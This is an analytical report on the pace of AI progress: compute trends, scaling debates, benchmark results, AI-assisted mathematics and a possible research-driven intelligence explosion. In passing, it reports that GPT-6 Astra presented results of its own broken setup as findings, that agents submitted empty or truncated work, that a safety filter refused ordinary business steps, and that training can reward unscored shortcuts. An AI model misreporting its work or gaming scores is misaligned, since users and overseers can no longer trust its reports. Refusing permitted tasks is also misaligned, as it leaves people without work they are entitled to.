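Developers can also get more out of the compute they have. Effective compute includes these gains, so it doubles when an algorithm needs half as many operations for the same result. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends over the past decade. Each year, hardware has delivered about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year.

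If tenfold annual growth continued, effective compute would be 1,000 times today's level after three years and 10 billion times after ten. Genewein and colleagues call the tenfold estimate conservative, but they warn that errors in its three factors compound. If every factor were 20% lower, effective compute would grow about 5.8-fold a year, and if every factor were 20% higher, it would grow about 19-fold. After ten years, those two forecasts would differ almost 200,000-fold.

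The algorithmic factor is the most disputed of the three. The threefold figure is close to older estimates for pre-training that covered 2012 to 2023. Anson Ho and colleagues used a broader method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They put model ability and test difficulty on a single scale, which let them compare old and new models that had never taken the same test. They then estimated how much of the improvement over time came from compute and attributed the rest to software. According to Epoch AI's summary, they found that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If the factor is six instead of three, effective compute would grow more than 22-fold a year.

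*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress of 16-fold to 60-fold a year by tracking the model that used the least compute to reach each level of ability. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers are widely thought to have made up for poor algorithms with a lot of compute. A model that uses compute inefficiently is easy to improve on, so the higher figure probably overstates how fast the best methods are improving. It may still interest a company that wants to know how quickly rivals can copy a breakthrough.

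### Was it scaling that worked?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan is not a sceptic about scaling, since he also led the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous.

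The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But Kaplan only said "most", and Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ operations, so 10²⁶ is about 170 times as many. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about a month to do 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI already had more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra.

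Kaplan's statement weakens the simplest version of the scaling argument, in which developers keep their methods unchanged and buy more chips. It is much less of a problem for the looser version, in which they keep the general approach and steadily improve it. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains in efficiency to many small changes that add up, and only a few to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

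Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers: a technique might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A developer with only small computers would never see most of the benefit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the transformer as this kind of technique, since its advantage over the older design grows with scale. Researchers also need compute to test which ideas work. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

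Some of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under a doubling each year.

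That is well below the threefold and sixfold estimates, probably because the experiment was small and left out reinforcement learning. The largest budget was 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Patel and Han acknowledge that small models benefit unusually from clean text, and that the main value of better recipes may be to stop very large training runs from breaking down. The study therefore doesn't show that data contributed three times as much as architecture to progress at OpenAI or Anthropic, but it does suggest that progress depends partly on a supply of good text, which may run out.

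### Data, power, chips and money

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla formula, a model of any size trained once on all of it would still have a loss of at least 1.73, because the third term depends only on the amount of data and would not shrink as the model grew.

Under Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of 10²⁶ operations is to train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. But a model that size is expensive to run, so developers train smaller ones on much more text. Patel and Han say that the leading models use up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio. At 100 times the ratio, 10²⁶ operations would train a model with about 90 billion parameters on 180 trillion tokens, more than half of Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text.

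Developers can repeat text, but repeating it many times gives worse results than using a larger collection of lower-quality text. They can also have models write new text, and all the leading companies do, though Patel and Han did not test how well this works. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get around the shortage fairly smoothly by having models learn from their own experience in simulations and in the real world. This seems likely for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, but more doubtful for management or diplomacy.

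Power is a looser limit for now. A cluster of 100,000 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling. Genewein and colleagues say the compute used in the largest runs has grown fourfold a year for a decade. If that continued, a run in five years would need about 1,000 times as much. Doing that in one month on today's chips would take 150 gigawatts, nearly a third of average electricity use in the United States. If chips became 1.5 times as efficient each year, it would take 20 gigawatts. Spreading the run over six months would lower that to a little over 3 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. A company could plausibly get that much power, but it would have to start years in advance.

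Most of the extra compute comes from buying more hardware, so it requires more money. OpenAI, for example, still expects to add enough Nvidia chips to have about five times as many as it used to train Astra. Growth of that kind can't continue indefinitely. A developer that spent $1 billion on chips this year and increased its spending 2.5-fold annually would spend $98 billion a year five years later and $9.5 trillion a year ten years later, more than the output of any country except the United States and China. Investors would want to see revenue long before then.

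If spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still increase effective compute 4.5-fold a year, according to estimates by Genewein and colleagues. That may be too optimistic, because algorithmic progress partly depends on compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) doubt that compute can keep growing at its current rate through 2030. Their forecasts use a model in which investment in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress, so a spending slowdown would slow both the growth of compute and the improvement of algorithms.

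### Do developers need new methods?

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents answered before the mathematical results of 2026 and "current approaches" could mean pre-training alone or everything that developers were doing at the time. The larger survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss can't replace it, because its answers are from 2023 and it asked when machines would reach various levels, not whether scaling would be enough to reach them.

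Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models are the wrong design. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of taking an answer irretrievably off course, an answer of 1,000 tokens will almost never be right. But current models often notice their mistakes and go back, and the long proofs of 2026 would have been practically impossible if errors built up this way.

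LeCun also argues that text leaves out much of how the physical world works. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text. Most of what the child sees concerns how objects move and what happens when someone pushes them, which people seldom write down. LeCun therefore wants AI to learn a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the AI's own actions. In the design LeCun favours, one network turns a video into a compact description and a second predicts the description of what comes next, so the system does not have to predict every visual detail, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. The AI can then plan by trying out actions in its model and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome.

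Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to build, was trained on over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is promising for robotics but far from general intelligence. A system also would not need to be good at handling objects to do most intellectual work.

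Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2024 that pre-training as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. A year later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research. His more fundamental criticism was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

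OpenAI's pre-training restarted in 2026, which counts against the claim that pre-training was finished. But Kaplan's statement fits well with a return to research, since better ideas seem to have mattered more than bigger computers. The complaint about generalisation is harder to dismiss. Training on more practice problems can hide the weakness in any field where developers can generate them, but the weakness would remain in other fields.

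Richard Sutton's criticism is awkward for advocates of scaling because he wrote an essay they often cite, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). It argued that general methods that exploit more compute eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Sutton does not think language models are a general method of this kind, because they learn from what people have written, and predicting text gives them no goal in the world and no way to find out whether an action worked. He wants agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions.

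Reinforcement learning addresses part of this objection, since it gives a model a goal and scores its actions. But a model of any size still normally stops learning when it is released. Developers can reply that letting models keep notes and retraining them often may be good enough for most jobs, or that they will add continual learning when someone works out how, as they added large-scale reinforcement learning after 2023.

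Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) go further in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, finding it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then look for whatever is missing. Genewein and colleagues are less sure. They think current methods could continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but may equally well reach their natural limits by then.

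More computing power and text alone probably won't be enough for AGI, since they would not make a model keep learning after its release. Today's methods with several more years of improvements are much harder to rule out, because improvements to these methods have already overcome obstacles that critics thought would require a new design, such as the accumulation of errors that LeCun expected.

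## What can today's AI do, and what is still missing?

The best evidence that today's methods can produce general intelligence comes from mathematics, unfamiliar games and long programming tasks, while ordinary office work most clearly suggests that something is still missing.

### Mathematics

In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In 2024 they could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2025 they could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Research was still much harder for them. When mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems in 2025, it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in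 Math Has Arrived* (2026).

AI began solving famous math problems in 2026, as Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May an OpenAI model settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September another of its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

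The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function, ζ(s), to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a smooth estimate. For example, the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million.

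Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it the next day, and it passed. Mathematicians will need longer to understand it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Claude also had an expert to guide it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began the search in a simpler setting, then moved it to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

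Few people expected the proof so soon. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

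### Unfamiliar games

Models can learn mathematics from an enormous literature. The ARC-AGI-3 test is meant to remove that kind of advantage. It uses newly invented small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

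The software company MindStudio points out that scores on OpenAI's adapted setup can't fairly be compared with older models' scores, which came from less favourable conditions. The ARC Prize team called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that a near-perfect score was not proof of general intelligence. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games after March. But a rise from under 1% to over 70% in eight months is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only handle situations like those in their training data.

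### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of succeeding. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long the model works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs the model on each task six times. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, which one can write as

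P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In August 2025 the LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's time horizons for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that β is about 0.8 and GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks.

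METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

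Long horizons are hard to estimate because long tasks are scarce and expensive. Someone has to write a task that takes weeks, then pay several experts to do it. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. When a model solves nearly every task, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities with them. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates.

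Equal doublings of AI's time horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent doublings more impressive than some earlier ones.

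METR also lists reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do a day's work in any job. The test tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with success criteria a computer can check. The people AI is compared with are more like new hires than employees who already know the project.

### How well does AI do real jobs?

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. These tasks were not designed to be graded by a computer, and Epoch AI marked the results against the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that it could hand over the task. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and none of their work was good enough to use without revision.

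In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, whereas a careful researcher would have suspected the setup first.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six recent models. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

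"None on any task" makes AI look slightly less capable than it is. Epoch AI had already dropped the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers remove whatever the models can do, the remaining tasks will understate how much of the job AI can take over.

Agents did much worse on paid freelance work in late 2025. The Remote Labor Index gave them whole projects that clients had bought on freelance platforms, and the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Scale AI, which helped create the index, found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Some agents submitted truncated videos or empty folders. These figures are a useful baseline, but they come from models several generations behind today's.

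Scores on newer tests of office work vary widely. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays. The models had to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction as their responsibilities changed. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed less than 20%. Fable 5.1 completed 31.4% of the 657 business tasks in Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, even with a second model taking over steps that Fable's safety filter refused.

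### Learning after release and from few examples

Continual learning is a model's ability to gain lasting new skills from experience after its release. Richard Sutton considers learning from one's own experience essential to intelligence. Tests rarely measure continual learning directly because most start each task afresh, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero points for storing long-term memories. This gap matters most in jobs where people improve over months. METR compares models with new hires, so its results don't show how models compare with employees who have had a year to learn the job.

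Since 2025, developers have become much better at getting models to use information from earlier in a task. The difference between Astra's scores of 70.3% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3 gives some idea of how much this can help. But models still depend on notes and retraining to retain what they learn after the task ends.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has long argued that intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, so he regards learning from few examples as fundamental. Ilya Sutskever similarly complains that models generalise much worse than people. Models have improved enormously since March on ARC-AGI-3, the clearest measure of this ability, but their progress elsewhere is less convincing. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, and it still produced a chart cluttered with information, while a designer given the same task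 made a simple one. The colours and fonts were presumably easier for the model to learn than what the designers had chosen to leave out.

### Questions and judgement

In his essay *Mathematics is more than proof*, Toby Ord accepts that AI is starting to automate proof, but he sees very little evidence that it can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Someone had to invent group theory before anyone could prove theorems about groups, and that invention was worth more than most of the theorems.

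Much of the record so far supports Ord. In August, the mathematician Daniel Litt observed in *The End of Mathematics* (2026) that the models and their users seemed to be solving the same problems. For example, three groups found very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously. Litt also noted that some results had a "last mile" character, because AI finished a problem after other people's deep recent work. The Riemann proof may be different. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the problem because solving it would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams points out that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains either.

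Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions. He adds that AI research needs this ability less than mathematics does, since developers mainly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and they can test that. This is a good answer for a company that already has a list of well-defined problems, but it is less help to one that doesn't know what its next product should be. Nobody has a good measure of how much AI has improved at choosing questions since 2025.

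There is a little more evidence about a closely related weakness, judgement on tasks that are hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI has similarly reported that its models do less well on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

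Yet METR also rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". The newer rating seems inconsistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is low, but the change still indicates progress. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

The same weakness appears in programming when people check the work. According to a March result in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark. Automatic tests can check whether a program gives the right output, but they rarely check whether another programmer could maintain it. Reinforcement learning can go wrong in the same way because it needs a score,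 and if good work in a field is hard to score, the training will reward something else.

### Reliability and physical work

A 50% success rate is enough when someone can easily check the result and try again, but not for running a payroll. With GPT-5's value of β, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes. The 99% figure is only an illustration, because it extrapolates the curve well beyond what METR can measure, but it shows how misleading the 50% horizon can be for someone who needs dependable work.

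METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, and expects higher levels of reliability to follow. Some commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, thought the 80% horizon had started to lag behind, though others attributed the gap to noise in the 50% figures. After its June test, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model occasionally misread nuanced instructions on difficult tasks, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success and which information to focus on. Few people call reliability a fundamental barrier, and the growth in time horizons is a good reason to doubt that it is one.

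There is less evidence on physical work. In July 2025 METR applied its method to nine benchmarks, including some for robotics and self-driving cars, and found that AI's performance generally improved at rates similar to the seven-month doubling METR had first measured for software. The horizons themselves differed a great deal between fields. The analysis is too old to show whether robots have shared in the faster progress since then. Yann LeCun considers an understanding of the physical world fundamental to intelligence. But robots matter less for AGI defined by intellectual work than for automating the economy.

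### Do famous proofs mean that AI is nearly general?

Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". If he is right, a system that can prove it should be close to matching people at everything else. But Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The comparison between the leading models supports Williams. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work. Even skill at programming, which is also easy to check, does not simply track skill at mathematics. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but scored 164 on the software part, behind Fable 5.1's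 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on 206 professional tasks, where GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering.

Earlier forecasts of automation were wrong for the same reason. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train them. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so AI's good results on scans did not mean it could do the whole job.

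Other forecasts were wrong only about timing. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, implied that models would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that August, but a commenter replying to tdo noted that they had reached only about 75%. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled arguments for expecting an eight-hour time horizon by the same month, when GPT-5's was only a little over two hours. Models have since comfortably passed eight hours.

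The mathematics is still evidence of generality, because it covers many fields and required models to combine ideas that specialists had kept apart. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard because it falls well behind people at important parts of many tasks. His assessment seems about right, although his definition leaves out work with other people, which takes up much of the day in most office jobs.

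### Does failure at ordinary jobs mean that AI needs a new design?

On ORGWorld, a test of office work, most models completed fewer than 20% of the simulated days, but one completed almost 70%. All of them were presumably language models with broadly similar training, which suggests that the design of language models does not make office work impossible for them. Epoch AI's best average also rose quickly, from 65% to 82% between October and November, assuming that the two rounds are comparable.

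A model can also meet most of a job's requirements and still fail nearly every time, just as a small error rate per step can ruin a long proof. If a client insists on ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will satisfy the client on only about 14% of jobs. Success rates like the 2.5% on freelance projects may therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, without any change in the models' design.

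Claims that language models had hit a wall have a poor record. Patel recalls asking Anthropic's chief executive two years earlier why models that knew so much could not connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. Models now do this routinely in mathematics. *METR Time Horizons* made a milder forecast, that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning became a large part of what developers spent on computing. METR's November figure of 3.6 months per doubling nearly matches the pace in that post, so growth had not slowed by then, but it could still slow in 2027.

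The failure of past predictions doesn't show that every remaining gap will close in the same way. Developers could generate endless practice problems in mathematics and programming, but they can't do that for deciding which product to build. Continual learning is the gap most likely to need a new method, because getting better at short tasks doesn't help a model retain what it learns. How much this matters depends on the job. A company can brief a model every morning on how to handle invoices, but it would find it much harder to write down what an experienced salesperson knows about a client.

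## Could AI that does AI research lead to superintelligence?

AI that was good enough at AI research could help build models with the abilities it still lacks, such as continual learning. In recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, and the improved AI speeds up the next improvement. If each round came faster than the last, human-level AI might become superintelligence within a few years or even months, which people call an intelligence explosion. AI would still speed up progress if each round took longer than the last, but the effect would gradually fade.

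### How the loop works

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the loop into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, since a developer can run more copies of it and each copy does better work. More labour adds to total research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments. More effort produces better AI.

Suppose a developer finds a way to run its AI researchers on half as much computing power. It can now run twice as many of them on the same chips. The next improvement of the same size will arrive sooner than the last one did if it takes less than twice as much work, and later if it takes more.

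Forecasters summarise this with a number called r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency here means the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do. Let A be software efficiency and R the total research effort so far, both equal to 1 at the start. Then

A = R^r.

If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A. Effort therefore accumulates at the rate

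dR/dt = kA = kR^r,

where k is a constant. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before it, but twice as many researchers do the work, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1. Here is what happens if the first one takes six months:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time to a 16-fold gain |
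|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | 15 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 7.5 years |

With r = 2, the equation makes software infinitely efficient after about 20 months, which can't happen. At some point the remaining improvements would become so hard to find that r fell below 1, and the explosion would end. Software could still have improved enormously by then.

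Nobody has measured r well. In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for every case in the table.

The calculation also leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general model. It draws AI progress as a diagram of quantities that affect one another, and gives each link an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of a feedback loop depends on the product of the elasticities around it.

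In the r model, the elasticities are 1 (software to labour), 1 (labour to effort) and r (effort to software), so their product is r. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a 1% rise in labour alone raises research effort by only 0.5%. The product is then r/2, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. But better software may make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. If a 1% improvement in software supplied 2% more labour, the product would be r again. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion often disagree about one of these links.

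In a rough calculation with existing data, Cunningham and colleagues found that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seemed to be getting stronger. AI could still double the speed of progress at a developer that is also hiring people and buying chips, even if the loop would fade without the new people and chips.

### How much faster is Anthropic getting?

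METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of how much AI is already speeding up AI research at one company. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public mostly has to rely on AI companies for such details.

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between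 March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast" but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

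The data on unreleased models are the most valuable part of the assessment. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the newer internal models rule out that explanation; they at least make it much less likely.

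### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the group behind *AI 2027*, and in August even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%.

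The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration.

AI developers are using AI much more in their own work, but this doesn't settle whether it could lead to superintelligence. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "led" over 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used coding agents most heavily went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000 during the summer, though they didn't necessarily get seven times as much done. People also still do a lot of the work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet produce major advances in the core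 of model training without people's help, although researchers saw "signs of life".

Readers can't check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic says, plausibly, that the redactions remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. But the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate r. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and outsiders can't verify that judgment.

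Small differences in these numbers matter for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

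### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

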